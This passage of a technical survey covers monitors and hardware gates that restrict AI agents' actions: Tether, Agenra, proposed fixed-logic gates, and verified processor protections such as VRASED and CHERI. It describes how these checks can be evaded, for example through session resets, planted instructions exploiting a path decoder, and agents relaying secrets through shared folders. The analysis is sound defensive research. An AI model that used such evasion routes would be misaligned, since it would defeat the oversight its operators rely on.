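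A decision that depends on past events is only as reliable as the record of them. Dogwood's published interpreter is for testing, and production use of the language requires trusted timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage. AWS evaluates these rules against a "policy session", a group of related calls. A limit that counts only the current session's calls resets when a new session begins, so an agent that can open sessions might be able to escape it.

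History also makes a policy harder to analyse. Cedar has tools that can prove facts about a set of rules, but they do not support Dogwood's history conditions. Two research systems from 2026 show that proofs about such policies are still possible.

### Tether and labels on files

With a single "seen" bit, an agent that has read a secret can send nothing out afterwards. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for coding agents that also gives every file its own label. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and issues the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because copying transferred the inventory's label to the report.

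Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back its network requests. It records the command's calls to the operating system, translates them into actions such as "copy" or "upload", and checks these against the policy and the current labels. If every action passes, Tether makes the changes real and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

The researchers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify seven properties of their test policy for action sequences of any length. One is that data labelled "secret" never enters the agent's working memory if none was there at the start. The proofs assume that Tether has translated the operating system calls correctly. Testing and simulated attacks exposed gaps in that translation. One gap involved hard links, which give a file a second name. Attacks succeeded 40% of the time against an early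 version and never against the third.

Sistla and colleagues then replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, 344 with attacks and 1,590 without. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Claude Code in which a language model judges commands before they run:

| Monitor | Attack runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
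| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

The 100% figure covers only runs whose actions Tether can model, and it cannot model database queries or programs left running in the background. The researchers also estimate that 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other depend on the meaning of the content, such as malicious code written to a file that the agent may edit. No formal monitor can judge those runs. They refined the policy by testing it on benchmark runs, so its false-alarm rate may be higher on unfamiliar tasks.

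Keeping history directly causes some false alarms. If an agent searches every file on a machine for a word, Tether treats the agent as having read all the secrets in those files and blocks its further actions. This happened in 17 of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked.

### Agenra and permissions that run out

Adding a permitted row to a combinational gate never makes it block something it passed before, but widening a permission can have that effect when permissions run out. In an example from *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), an agent has two single-use permissions, which the monitor tries in order: delete B, then delete A. The agent can delete A and then B. If an administrator widens the first permission to cover either object, deleting A uses it up, and the remaining permission doesn't cover B. The agent can then delete A twice, but it can no longer finish its task of deleting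 A and then B.

A better rule for choosing permissions would not always prevent this. Suppose one single-use permission covers A or B, another covers A or C, and the agent asks for A. The monitor should keep the first permission if the next request will be B and the second if it will be C. It cannot predict which, so it will sometimes choose wrongly.

Agenra is a policy language with a core written in Lean that checks each call and deducts permissions before the call runs. It can also certify that a revised policy still permits every sequence of calls that the old one did. The researchers tested this on 51 revisions they wrote. Agenra certified all 21 that kept every old sequence and none of the 30 that lost some. The certificate does not show that the new policy is safe. For example, raising a limit from one email to two keeps every old sequence but also lets the agent send the public summary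 of a confidential report twice.

These proofs assume that the agent makes one call at a time, so they don't cover the simultaneous transfers in the AWS example. They also don't cover resets, and they rely on unverified Python code to translate policies and pass on calls. When Agenra can't certify a revision, it can search sequences of calls and approvals up to a chosen length. For the report task, the search took about 0.8 seconds for sequences of up to six events and 154 seconds for up to eight. The pump gate's 256 rows, by contrast, cover runs of any length.

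Tests with live agents provide little evidence that Agenra is better than a simpler check. In one set of trials, Shivakumar and colleagues attacked agents built on two models, Qwen and Hermes. Without a guard, Qwen sent the raw report in 15 of 20 runs and Hermes in one of 20. Agenra and a guard the researchers wrote by hand for the task both reduced these figures to zero. Under attack, Qwen completed only five of its 20 tasks and Hermes completed ten, with or without a guard.

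In a pilot described in a forum post, an independent developer compared checks with and without history more directly, using one inexpensive model and synthetic versions of email, remote login, code hosting and payment services. The developer designed four attacks and four similar legitimate tasks and ran each once under each of three arrangements, for 24 runs in total. All four attacks reached their forbidden outcome when there was no check. Three did when each call was checked alone, and the model abandoned the fourth without being blocked. None did when the check kept history. All the legitimate tasks succeeded under every arrangement.

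This matches the theory, but the developer chose attacks whose individual steps looked harmless, so the result is weak evidence of how often such attacks occur or succeed elsewhere. Even if the four attacks had been a random sample, zero successes would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of about 50%.

### When a narrow role is enough

One counterargument is that an agent with few enough permissions doesn't need a check with memory. In a related argument for simple rules, AWS says enforcement can scale only if policies are easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour.

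The reply is correct when every combination of the role's permitted actions is acceptable, in any order and any number of times. In the pump example, the reader may only read the reports and the settings file. If the company doesn't mind the settings appearing in the agent's summaries, no sequence of reads can do harm, and the fixed gate is sufficient. If the settings are confidential and the summaries go to an outside contractor, the company again has the problem of sending after reading. It can solve this without memory by removing the settings file from the reader's permissions. Tether's test policy similarly protects its most sensitive data by refusing every read of a file labelled "secret", whatever the agent has done before. The labels can still move, however, when the agent copies files.

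The condition has to hold for the whole group of agents that can pass data to each other. Suppose one agent may read secrets but not send, and another may send but not read secrets. Each role looks safe on its own, but if the agents share a folder, the first can leave a secret there for the second to send.

Spending limits fail the condition for any role that can make repeated payments. The company could give the agent a prepaid account and top it up to $5,000 each morning. The gate would then not need a counter, because the bank would keep track of how much the agent had spent.

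Some jobs also need two permissions that are dangerous together. A customer service agent has to read a customer's record and then write to that customer. Removing either permission makes the agent useless, but keeping both lets it send one customer's record to another. The check therefore has to store whose record the agent has read. It can use this history to make the agent's role narrower than any fixed table of permissions could. Schneider made this point about the principle of least privilege, the rule that each program should have only the access its task requires. If what the task requires can depend on what has already happened, the agent can have permission to write to one customer at a time instead of all of them.

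## Proposals for fixed-logic gates on AI actions

The pump gate is a teaching example, but several people have proposed similar hardware checks for real AI systems. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the boldest claim, that the right hardware could make it "provably physically impossible" for a system to break a rule.

### Provable contracts

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro, an AI researcher, start from the fact that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something impossible. They want dangerous or powerful machines, such as drones, DNA synthesisers and the chips that run AI models, to check a formal rule before they act. They call such a check a "provable contract", and they call a device governed by one "provably compliant hardware". For example, an AI chip might run only programs that come with a mathematical proof that they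 meet a specification. An untrusted AI system could write both the program and the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a proof checker with only 300 lines of code.

Their proposal needs much more than a logic gate. A proof checker is a program and needs memory, and "provable meta-contracts" would set the rules for changing other contracts. But the reasoning is the same as for the pump gate: if a small device provably enforces a rule, it doesn't matter how capable or hostile the AI system is.

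They also argue that nothing short of proof is enough. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. So if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a capable attacker may find. However, the theorem is about mathematical models that satisfy the axioms, and it can't show that a particular chip on a particular circuit board does.

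### What a proof about a device covers

This is the first of several objections in Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). His example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars. Its engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that bugs would not make the onboard software fail. The guarantee did not cover a short circuit, a defective transistor or the landing itself. Dickson cited an analysis that attributed about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%. The pump gate has the same limitation. Its truth table has no row for a switch that has stuck closed or for an intruder who bypasses the gate with a wire.

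Omohundro argued in the comments below the essay that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday devices, and that designers can choose devices that are easy to verify. He pointed out that bridges stand for decades because engineers follow tested design rules, and that an AI system could supply a proof that its bridge design follows them. Another commenter answered that a malicious designer could obey every rule and still build a bridge that collapses, because the rules are meant for designers who want their bridges to stand. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice probably wouldn't withstand powerful adversaries, but he thought this was a reason to demand proofs that cover every attack available to a specified class of adversary.

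A third reader observed that power sources in circuit diagrams never fail. Omohundro conceded that "we can't prevent physical failures" and said the aim was to bound their probability and limit the damage. This claim is much weaker than physical impossibility, and it still needs methods that did not exist in 2023. Tegmark and Omohundro list several open problems, including bounding the error from treating a physical device as a computation, proving that a device would detect every possible form of tampering, and making sensors trustworthy. They also mention a chip backdoor in which a rare instruction gradually charges a hidden capacitor until it gives an attacker access. A proof about the chip's intended logic would not cover the capacitor.

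Dickson's objection is strongest when the rule concerns complicated effects in the world. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require modelling the human body. Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark wanted simpler controls, such as a synthesiser that works only when an authority has digitally signed the sequence. One commenter similarly said of software that it is realistic to prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, but not that its ordinary-looking requests will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database.

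Proving a role gate's logic correct is realistic because its rule refers only to the gate's own inputs and output. After the proof, the designer still has to estimate how often the hardware will fail and state who they assume has no physical access to it.

### Four designs

Four proposals resemble the pump gate more closely. *Amygdalic Decision Architecture for Embedded AI Systems* (Sudhakar, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, describes a circuit that limits a vision model to a fixed list of actions. BRIK64's *Hardware that says no* is a web page for a planned coprocessor that its maker labels a concept. *Closing the Authorization Gap* (Reichwein, 2026) presents the Quadzistor, a gate that Reichwein's company, AI², is developing. *Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026) describes a two-stage check. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the body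 that develops internet standards.

None of the four reports a working hardware device or a test by outsiders. The table gives the proposers' own descriptions.

| Proposal | Position | Main inputs | Stored state | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudhakar | Between a vision model and actuators | Class numbers from the model | None in the lookup function | Design and proof sketch |
| BRIK64 | On the link between an AI chip and its host computer | An "action descriptor" | Up to 256 replaceable policies | Software version |
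| Reichwein | Between an AI system and the equipment it controls | Position, velocity and three less concrete categories | Signing key and log | Design and written proofs |
| Das | Where a tool call takes effect | Details of the call and a single-use authorisation | Used authorisations and policy versions | Python program with 58 tests |

In Sudhakar's design, a camera feeds several small image classifiers on a cheap AI chip. Each classifier sends the number of its most likely class to an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers can configure after manufacture. A lookup table in the FPGA converts these numbers into one action from a fixed list. For a factory inspection line, the list is "pass", "reject", "flag human" and "halt line". The table maps any combination without its own entry to a safe default.

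Sudhakar claims that the output always comes from the list, even if an attacker has corrupted the model. The argument is sound if the FPGA and actuator circuits work and no other path reaches the actuators. Sudhakar also assumes that the link carries the class numbers without errors, but the claim doesn't need this, since a garbled number would still select an output on the list.

Sudhakar makes clear that the guarantee doesn't cover whether the action is the right one. A corrupted classifier could pass every defective part. One of the medical examples has "administer A" on its list, and the circuit handles each camera frame separately, so nothing in the table would stop a faulty model from choosing that action repeatedly, just as a gate without memory can't stop repeated payments. Another problem is that the design encodes each class as an 8-bit number, which allows only 256 classes, but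 one of its example classifiers has 500.

BRIK64 says its coprocessor would consist of hardwired circuits "with no firmware", but the specifications include flash memory for policies, which can be updated while the device is running. Anyone who can load a policy can therefore change what the device allows. A verification unit is supposed to certify each policy first, but BRIK64 describes only a check that every input leads to either ALLOW or BLOCK, which is also true of a policy that always returns ALLOW.

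The coprocessor's position is a bigger problem. An AI chip normally returns numbers, which software on the host computer turns into text and then into tool calls, so the link between the chip and the host usually carries no tool call to check. If host software has to supply the action descriptor, the device depends on that software. BRIK64's threat model covers compromised or misaligned models, but it excludes a compromised host operating system and people with physical access. For now, BRIK64 offers a tool that turns policies into ordinary software checks, the kind of protection its page says attackers can circumvent. It expects an FPGA version in 12 to 18 months and a dedicated chip in 24 to 36 months.

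The Quadzistor combines four separate checks. Reichwein works out only one in detail, which estimates how soon a machine will reach the edge of its safe zone. Each check returns INHIBIT, CONDITIONAL, AFFIRM or NULL, where NULL means too little information. The device takes the lowest result in that order, so a single INHIBIT blocks the action. Reichwein calls NULL a "safe hold" and says that a detected fault forces INHIBIT, but his formula ranks NULL highest, so missing information in one check doesn't block the action. If the position check returns NULL and the other three return AFFIRM, the combined result is AFFIRM and the gate opens. A fail-closed version would block whenever any check returned NULL.

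Reichwein's threat model allows for a fully compromised AI system, and his proofs rely on isolating the device from it, so that the device's internal states are identical whatever the AI system sends. This can't be true of a device that evaluates and logs the AI system's requests. A more sensible condition is that those requests can't change the rules or the signing key. The AI system must also be unable to falsify the sensor's position reading. The key and log are stored state, but they are less dangerous than a writable role register because they record decisions without influencing them. Reichwein describes the design as "prototype-ready" and estimates a delay of about 7 microseconds.

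Das rejects the memoryless approach. In his design, a protected component examines a proposed call and issues an authorisation for it alone. Just before the call takes effect, a second component checks that the authorisation matches the call and has not been used or revoked, then marks it as used. A repeat of the same $50 refund would fail. The draft forbids relying on a bare "allow" signal. The authorisation also contains a digest, a short code computed from the call's details, so it becomes invalid if an attacker changes $50 to $5,000. Das lists 20 threats, including prompt injection, substituted tools and alternative routes to the same effect.

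His Python program passed all 58 of its tests. In one, only one of 100 simultaneous attempts to use the same authorisation succeeded. Das acknowledges that the program is not a hardware security boundary and has no formal proof. The sample policy caps each refund at $500 but doesn't include a running total, so it can't enforce a daily limit. A companion draft, *Attestation-Bound Execution Finality for AI Accelerators and Confidential Workloads*, applies the same approach to AI chips.

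### Turning text into fixed fields

A logic gate needs a fixed set of bits, but a language-model agent produces text, so a decoder has to translate the text into bits. If the decoder gets the meaning wrong, the gate will evaluate the wrong request, even if the gate itself works correctly. The decoder is therefore part of the trusted computing base, and it is usually far more complicated than the gate.

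The easiest input for the decoder is a structured tool call that names a tool and its arguments. If the agent writes a program instead, the decoder has to work out what the program will do, and no algorithm can do that for every program. Reichwein's device blocks any input that breaks a fixed grammar, so inputs that pass have the right form but may not describe the action accurately. Das's descriptor includes a "purpose" field, such as "customer refund", but a matching label doesn't prove the call's real purpose.

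Sudhakar avoids decoding text by having the model output only class numbers. This suits a sorting line, but a coding agent could do little with a short list of predefined actions. Another option is to put the gate lower down, such as on a disk cable, where commands already have fixed fields, and accept a coarser policy.

Omohundro proposes making the AI system prove that each action obeys the rules. A small proof checker could then replace much of the decoder. But proving that a program won't change the pump settings requires a formal description of the file system, and someone must check that this description matches the real file system.

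### The memory inside an FPGA

Sudhakar, BRIK64 and Reichwein all propose FPGA versions of their designs. An FPGA can compute a combinational function, but the function isn't permanently wired in. The chip contains many small lookup tables and programmable connections, and a configuration memory stores the settings for both. In many FPGAs this is ordinary rewritable memory, which the chip loads each time it powers up.

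Suppose an FPGA stored the pump gate's truth table as 256 bits, one for each row. The bit for 01 010 010, in which the reader writes to the settings file, should be 0. If radiation flips it to 1, the reader can change the pump settings until someone reloads the table, whereas a passing fault in a hardwired gate would clear by itself. Flipping any one of 23 such bits would give a valid role a permission that the policy denies. Faults in the connections could have wider effects. Sudhakar's guarantee assumes that no bits flip, and Sudhakar leaves the analysis of such faults to future work.

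An attacker could also replace the FPGA's whole configuration. On some boards, the main processor loads this configuration at start-up. If that processor also runs the model, malicious code on it might be able to load a table that permits everything. A proof about the original table would not apply to the replacement.

Engineers can disable the programming port after installation, or have the FPGA accept only digitally signed configurations. Signatures still allow updates, but the signing key and the circuit that checks signatures become part of the trusted computing base. To catch flipped bits, the device can regularly compare its configuration memory with a reference copy. For a gate as small as the pump's, it could also briefly disconnect the switch and rerun all 256 rows.

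Reichwein specifies write-once memory for the Quadzistor's rules, with no connection that would let the AI system write to it. This protection is stronger, provided the chip uses the write-once memory directly. Some chips copy its contents into rewritable memory at power-up, where bits can still flip. A chip with the gate permanently wired in avoids this problem, but any mistake in its policy can't be corrected.

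### One tool call from text to disk

Suppose the pump company puts its role gate between Agent B and a file server. Agent B is an operator, so it may write to the maintenance reports but only read the pump settings. A planted instruction makes it request a write to "reports/../settings/pump.cfg". The ".." means "go up one folder", so this path leads to the settings file.

The correct code for the request is 10 010 010, which the gate blocks. A faulty decoder might read only the first folder name, "reports", and produce 10 010 001, the code for an operator writing to the reports. The gate would pass that code, and the file server would then follow the full path and overwrite the pump settings.

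| Component | Must it be trusted? | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model that writes the call | No | It may request anything |
| Agent software that forwards the text | No, if the decoder works from the forwarded text | It may alter the request before the check |
| Decoder that extracts the operation and path | Yes | It labels a write as a read |
| Lookup from path to resource code | Yes | It gives the settings file the reports' code |
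| Source of the role code | Yes | It gives an operator the engineer's code |
| Gate and its configuration memory | Yes | A forbidden row gives 1 |
| Buffer and switch that hold the call | Yes | The call changes after the check, or gets through despite a 0 |
| File server that carries out the call | Yes | It interprets the path differently from the decoder |
| Wiring and network around the gate | Yes | The agent reaches the file server another way |

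The 256-row proof covers only the gate's logic. A digest like the one in Das's design would reveal a change to the call while it waited in the buffer. But a digest of the call's text alone wouldn't catch the mistake in this example, because the decoder and the file server would both have the same text.

The company could instead stop accepting file paths. The agent would choose a numbered resource, and the file server would hold the only list that links numbers to files. The decoder would then only have to copy the resource number, and the gate and the file server would use that same number. The company would still have to trust the file server and its list, and the agent could not work with a file until someone had assigned the file a number.

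## Processor access rules with machine-checked proofs

In the file-server example, the decoder was the weak point because it had to turn text into codes. A check inside a processor doesn't need a decoder, because every memory access already has fixed fields: the address, a wire that signals a read, a wire that signals a write, and the location of the current instruction. Researchers have attached small circuits to these wires and used computers to prove that the circuits follow their rules.

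### A rule that protects one key

Suppose the pump company wants to check whether a remote pressure sensor still runs its original software. The company sends the sensor a random number. The sensor uses a secret key to compute a short code from that number and its memory contents, then sends the code back. The company has the same key, so it can compute the expected code and compare the two. This procedure is called remote attestation. Malware that could read the key could stay hidden by computing the correct code for clean memory.

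De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2018), in *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation*, presented a design called VRASED that protects the key. It adds a small circuit to the MSP430, a 16-bit microcontroller common in cars and utility meters. Read-only memory holds the key and the one program that may use it, the trusted code. The circuit's rule for the key is: if the processor is executing an instruction outside the trusted code, and it is reading memory, and the address lies in the key region, reset the chip. In symbols:

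¬(PC ∈ CR) ∧ R_en ∧ (D_addr ∈ KR) → reset.

PC is the program counter, which holds the address of the current instruction. CR is the region that contains the trusted code, R_en is the read wire, D_addr is the address being read, and KR is the key region.

Everything to the left of the arrow is combinational logic, much like the pump gate, and needs only comparisons with fixed addresses and a few AND gates. The program counter serves as the role code. Malware can't simply claim the trusted role, because the counter enters the trusted region only when the processor executes the code there.

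The enforcement needs memory, however. A reset can take several clock cycles, and parts of the key may be in the processor's registers when it begins. If the reset wire depended only on the rule, it would drop as soon as the forbidden read ended, and other software might start before the chip had cleared those registers. VRASED therefore uses a machine with two states, Run and Reset. A violation moves it to Reset, and it stays there until the program counter reaches 0, which shows that the chip has cleared its registers. One stored bit, here called "held", is enough:

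reset = violation or (held and PC ≠ 0);
at the next clock tick, held becomes the current value of reset.

This bit is much less dangerous than a writable role register. Software can set it only by breaking the rule, which triggers a restart. Malware gains nothing from that, since any program on such a chip can already force a restart.

### What the proof covers

The rule protecting the key is not enough by itself. An attacker could jump into the middle of the trusted code and use a fragment of it to handle the key, or interrupt the code halfway and read what it left in memory. VRASED has ten rules in all. They require the trusted code to start at its first instruction, exit from its last, and run without interruption. The code has a private area of memory for its intermediate results, and outside that area it may write only to the area for its answer.

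Three of the rules concern direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device controller read and write memory without involving the processor. The controller uses its own address wires, so a rule that checks only the processor's wires would miss it reading the key. VRASED monitors both sets of wires and resets the chip if any DMA occurs while the trusted code is running.

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues wrote the rules in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. The rule about holding the reset, for example, is that whenever reset is 1, it stays 1 until PC is 0, or forever if that never happens. They checked the circuit against all ten rules with a model checker, a program that examines every state a finite machine can reach. The check took 0.28 seconds and under 14 megabytes of memory. By comparison, if each address takes 16 wires, the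 circuit has 52 input wires, and testing every row of its truth table at a billion rows a second would take about 52 days.

Another computer-checked proof showed that, under the ten rules, the returned code reflects all of the checked memory as it was when the trusted code started, and other software can never read the key. The last step was a conventional written argument that anyone who could fake the returned code could also break the cryptographic function that produces it. Cryptographers believe this function is secure but have not proved it.

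Careful specification also revealed a flaw in SMART, an earlier design with the same purpose. SMART switched interrupts off before using its key, but its design did not account for the short delay before the command took effect. An interrupt during that delay could expose the key.

VRASED needs little extra hardware. On a programmable chip, it added 122 lookup tables and 37 registers to the processor, increases of 6.6% and 5.4%. It also needs about 4.5 kilobytes of read-only memory and 2.3 kilobytes of reserved working memory. Checking 4 kilobytes of memory takes 0.45 seconds at 8 MHz. Sancus, which performs the whole attestation in hardware, is faster but needs 12 times as many extra lookup tables.

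These guarantees depend on assumptions about the processor that the proof does not cover. The program counter must always hold the address of the instruction being executed, the address and read wires must always match the actual memory access, and a reset must clear every register. The proof also assumes that the compiler translates the trusted code correctly, because no verified compiler existed for this kind of chip. It does not cover physical attacks.

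Such assumptions can fail. *Mind the Gap* (Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens, 2022) described attacks on VRASED that its proof had not ruled out, because the model behind the proof differed from the real system. The assumptions are also harder to meet on larger processors. A server processor works on many instructions at once, so no single number identifies the instruction being executed, and a designer would have to label each memory access with the instruction that made it.

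### Keeping code unchanged and making it run

VRASED can reveal that someone has changed a device's software, but it can't prevent the change. De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues (2022), in *CASU*, extended the same pattern to prevention. Their circuit resets the chip in two cases:

1. Anything other than the trusted code tries to write to the approved software or to the settings that show where it is.
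2. The program counter points to an instruction outside both the approved software and the trusted code.

Malware therefore cannot alter the approved program or run a new one that it has placed elsewhere in memory. The circuit again has two states. With VRASED included, it adds 99 lookup tables and 34 registers to the original processor. The model checker verified all the rules together in 0.9 seconds.

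CASU allows software updates so that bugs can be fixed, which would be impossible if all the software were in read-only memory. The trusted code installs a new program only if it comes with a valid authentication code computed with the secret key and has a higher version number than the current program. The version check stops an attacker from reinstalling an old program with a known flaw. The boundaries of the approved software are therefore stored values that can change, and the guarantee depends on the trusted code and on whoever holds the company's copy of the key.

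Neither rule prevents an attacker from making the approved program misuse its own instructions, because any sequence of instructions from within the approved region satisfies both rules.

Malware in control of a device can ignore a command to shut down or repair the device. *GAROTA* (Aliaj, De Oliveira Nunes and Tsudik, 2021) addresses this problem by guaranteeing that a chosen event, such as a high temperature reading, a timer or a network message, will cause a piece of trusted code to run. In one example, a sensor must sound an alarm when the temperature passes a limit, even if an attacker controls all its other software.

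GAROTA's guarantee that the alarm code will run is consistent with Schneider's result that a monitor can't enforce a requirement that something eventually happens, because GAROTA's circuit enforces only prohibitions. Untrusted software may not switch interrupts off, change the table that links each interrupt to a program, or alter the trusted code. If anything breaks these rules or disturbs the trusted code while it runs, the chip resets, and the trusted code is the first program to run after the start-up routine. The guarantee follows from these prohibitions and assumptions about the processor, such as that the processor always jumps to the address in the table when an enabled interrupt occurs.

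The theorem includes no deadline, so it would not satisfy a requirement to stop a motor within five seconds. It also does not show that the alarm code is correct, which Aliaj and colleagues leave to the developer. They exclude attackers who jam the network or flood it with traffic, which could prevent a stop command from arriving and triggering anything.

### Pointers that carry permissions

VRASED, CASU and GAROTA separate one trusted program from everything else, but a computer that runs an AI agent has to separate many programs from one another, and often many parts of one program. CHERI, a project of the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, does this by changing how pointers work.

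In an ordinary processor, a pointer is just a number that gives a memory address. If a program computes the wrong number, or an attacker tricks it into using one, the program can read or overwrite any memory the operating system lets it reach. CHERI replaces pointers with capabilities. A capability contains an address, the lower and upper bounds of a memory region, and a list of permissions such as "read", "write" and "execute". A hidden extra bit, the tag, marks it as genuine.

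Suppose the agent software has a capability for reading a document stored at addresses 8,000 to 8,999. Whenever the software uses it to read some bytes, the processor computes

allow = tag and read_permission and (address ≥ 8,000) and (address + size ≤ 9,000).

A request for 4 bytes at address 8,996 passes. A request for 4 bytes at 8,998 would run past the end of the allowed range, so the processor stops the program with an error. The full check also rejects "sealed" capabilities, which a program can hold and pass on but not use directly. Like VRASED's key rule, this check is combinational once its inputs are present.

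The inputs include the capability itself, which sits in a register or in memory and is therefore mutable state. Saltzer and Schroeder's machine needed a privileged mode to protect its stored bounds. CHERI instead lets ordinary programs handle capabilities but restricts how each instruction can change them:

- A program can copy a capability, shrink its bounds or remove permissions. If it tries to widen the bounds or add a permission, it does not get a valid capability.
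- If a program writes ordinary data over any part of a capability in memory, the processor clears the tag. An attacker who writes exactly the right bits therefore gets a number that the processor will refuse to use as a pointer.
- No ordinary instruction can set a tag on data.

When the machine starts, the first software to run holds capabilities for all of memory. It passes narrower ones to the operating system, which passes still narrower ones to programs. The document reader can give a helper routine access to 100 of its 1,000 bytes, and nothing the helper does to that capability will give it access to the other 900. Code cannot create more authority than it already holds, a property called monotonicity.

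Taking permission away is harder because a program may have copied a capability to many places, and each copy remains valid. To revoke the capability, the system has to find every copy in memory and registers and clear its tag, or ensure in advance that the program cannot keep a copy.

### The proof for Morello

The chip designer Arm built a prototype called Morello that adds CHERI to one of its server processor designs. Such a processor has hundreds of instructions, and a mistake in any one could let a program forge a capability. In *Verified Security for the Morello Capability-enhanced Prototype Arm Architecture* (2022), Bauereiss, Campbell and colleagues therefore set out to prove monotonicity for the entire instruction set.

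The theorem concerns reachable capabilities. These are the capabilities in a program's registers, those it can load from memory by using them, and those it can derive from either. Write Reach(s) for the set of capabilities that code can reach when the machine is in state s. For any run from state s₀ to state sₙ in which control does not pass to another security domain,

Reach(sₙ) ⊆ Reach(s₀).

The theorem holds whatever the code is trying to do, so it covers both badly written programs and malicious ones. Morello's designers limited what each instruction may do to a capability, so one proof covers all programs despite Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's undecidability result.

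Bauereiss and colleagues translated Arm's official 62,000-line specification into 210,000 lines for Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. To keep the work manageable, they identified a small set of properties that any CHERI instruction set must have, proved that these imply monotonicity, and showed that Morello's instructions have them.

Because of the condition about security domains, the theorem covers a program only until it calls the operating system, when control passes to code that holds more authority. The theorem doesn't show that the operating system will use that authority properly. If the agent software requests a write to the pump settings file and the operating system allows it, no instruction has violated monotonicity.

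The proof applies to the processor's specification, and Arm's circuits could differ from it. The researchers generated tests from the specification and used them to help check early versions of the hardware, but tests can't cover every case. For example, a brief electrical fault could set a tag bit and turn ordinary data into a capability. The theorem doesn't cover information that leaks through timing. It describes the processor's instructions, so it also doesn't cover memory accesses by other devices, such as a network card, which can write to memory without executing any of those instructions.

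### Other routes to the same memory

Complete mediation, the requirement that every access pass the check, is hard to achieve on a modern chip because many components can start their own memory requests, and a check on one does not cover the others. These components, called bus masters, include the main processor and may also include graphics processors, network adaptors, DMA controllers and compression engines.

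A check at the memory would cover every component that sends requests there, but it must be able to identify the sender of each one. Restuccia and colleagues tested this on a Xilinx chip with a built-in memory protection unit, connecting three hardware accelerators and trying to give each a private area of memory. The protection unit identifies senders by the ID attached to each request, but the chip's interconnect, which carries requests to memory, dropped the IDs. The unit therefore could not distinguish the accelerators or keep their memory areas private. OpenPULP, an open-source chip design with nine processor cores in two groups, had no default access control between the groups.

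An attacker can slow down legitimate memory requests even when a check at the memory denies every illegal one. When one accelerator flooded the interconnect with forbidden requests, the protection unit rejected them, but a legitimate 16-word access by another accelerator took 38.72 microseconds instead of 1.22. Restuccia and colleagues avoided the slowdown with AKER, whose checking modules stop a forbidden request before it enters the shared interconnect.

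The evidence for AKER is weaker than a proof. AKER's developers generated 316 properties for a single module, 1,438 for its connection to a trusted controller and 76 for a system with two modules, and checked them in simulation. Simulation covers only the sequences that engineers run, whereas VRASED's model checker covered every reachable state.

Debug ports are another route to a chip's memory. Engineers use them to read and change it during development and repair, often while the normal software is stopped. If a port stays open after the chip leaves the factory, anyone who can connect to it may bypass the rules that the processor applies to programs. The list of known hardware weaknesses that Restuccia and colleagues used includes debug interfaces with poor access control. A chip's designers therefore have to decide who may open the port, and include the mechanism that enforces this decision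 in the trusted computing base.

### Firewalls that guard everything except themselves

Most system builders cannot inspect a chip's circuit design, because manufacturers rarely publish it. They have only the manual, which can run to thousands of pages. *Sockeye* (Fiedler, Häussermann and colleagues, 2025) presents precise models of eight chips, based on the security-relevant parts of their manuals. Its tool uses a solver to search for a sequence of steps that breaks a stated security rule.

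One of the chips was the ThunderX-1, a 48-core server processor. Like many Arm chips, it uses TrustZone, which divides software into a Secure world and a Non-secure world. A firewall in front of the main memory has four configurable regions and is supposed to keep Non-secure software out of Secure memory. In a simplified version of the model, region 0 was Secure, region 1 was Non-secure, and regions 2 and 3 were unused. The solver found an attack with two steps:

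1. Non-secure software writes the value 1 to the setting for region 3, which opens that region to the Non-secure world.
2. It then writes to address 0, which lies in both region 0 and region 3. The firewall lets the write through.

The firewall checked requests for memory but not requests to change its own settings. This is the same flaw as the pump company's writable role register, here in a commercial product. Fiedler and colleagues confirmed on a real chip that Non-secure software could write to these settings. The manufacturer, Marvell, acknowledged that the flaw also affected its current OCTEON processors and issued a fix.

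The repair in the model is to require that any request to change the settings come from the Secure world. With this requirement, the solver found no attack of up to two steps. To cover attacks of any length, the researchers used an inductive invariant, the method described earlier for the lock bit. The invariant is that each of the four regions is unused, Secure or entirely outside the protected memory. The solver checks that this is true after start-up, that no single step can make it false, and that while it is true, no step can change protected memory. The original design fails the second check because writing to region 3's setting can make the invariant false.

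Sockeye found or reproduced problems on other chips too. They had different causes, although several involved DMA:

| Chip | Route around the protection | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| ThunderX-1, for servers | Non-secure software changes the firewall's settings | Flaw in the hardware |
| ASPEED AST2600, for managing servers remotely | The network adaptor can read and write Secure memory | The chip always treats the adaptor as Secure |
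| Texas Instruments OMAP 4460, for phones | A DMA controller changes the firewall's settings | Software did not configure the firewall properly |
| Raspberry Pi Pico 2, a small controller | Non-secure software raises the DMA engine's security level | Error in the manual; the real chip ignores the attempt |

The AST2600 can be made safe by letting only Secure software control the network adaptor, but that moves the adaptor's driver, which handles data from outside, into the part of the system that everyone has to trust. The OMAP chip's hardware can protect its firewall settings, but until software programs them correctly, any component that can reach their addresses can change them. A proof that the firewall enforces its settings would not help then, because an attacker could choose the settings.

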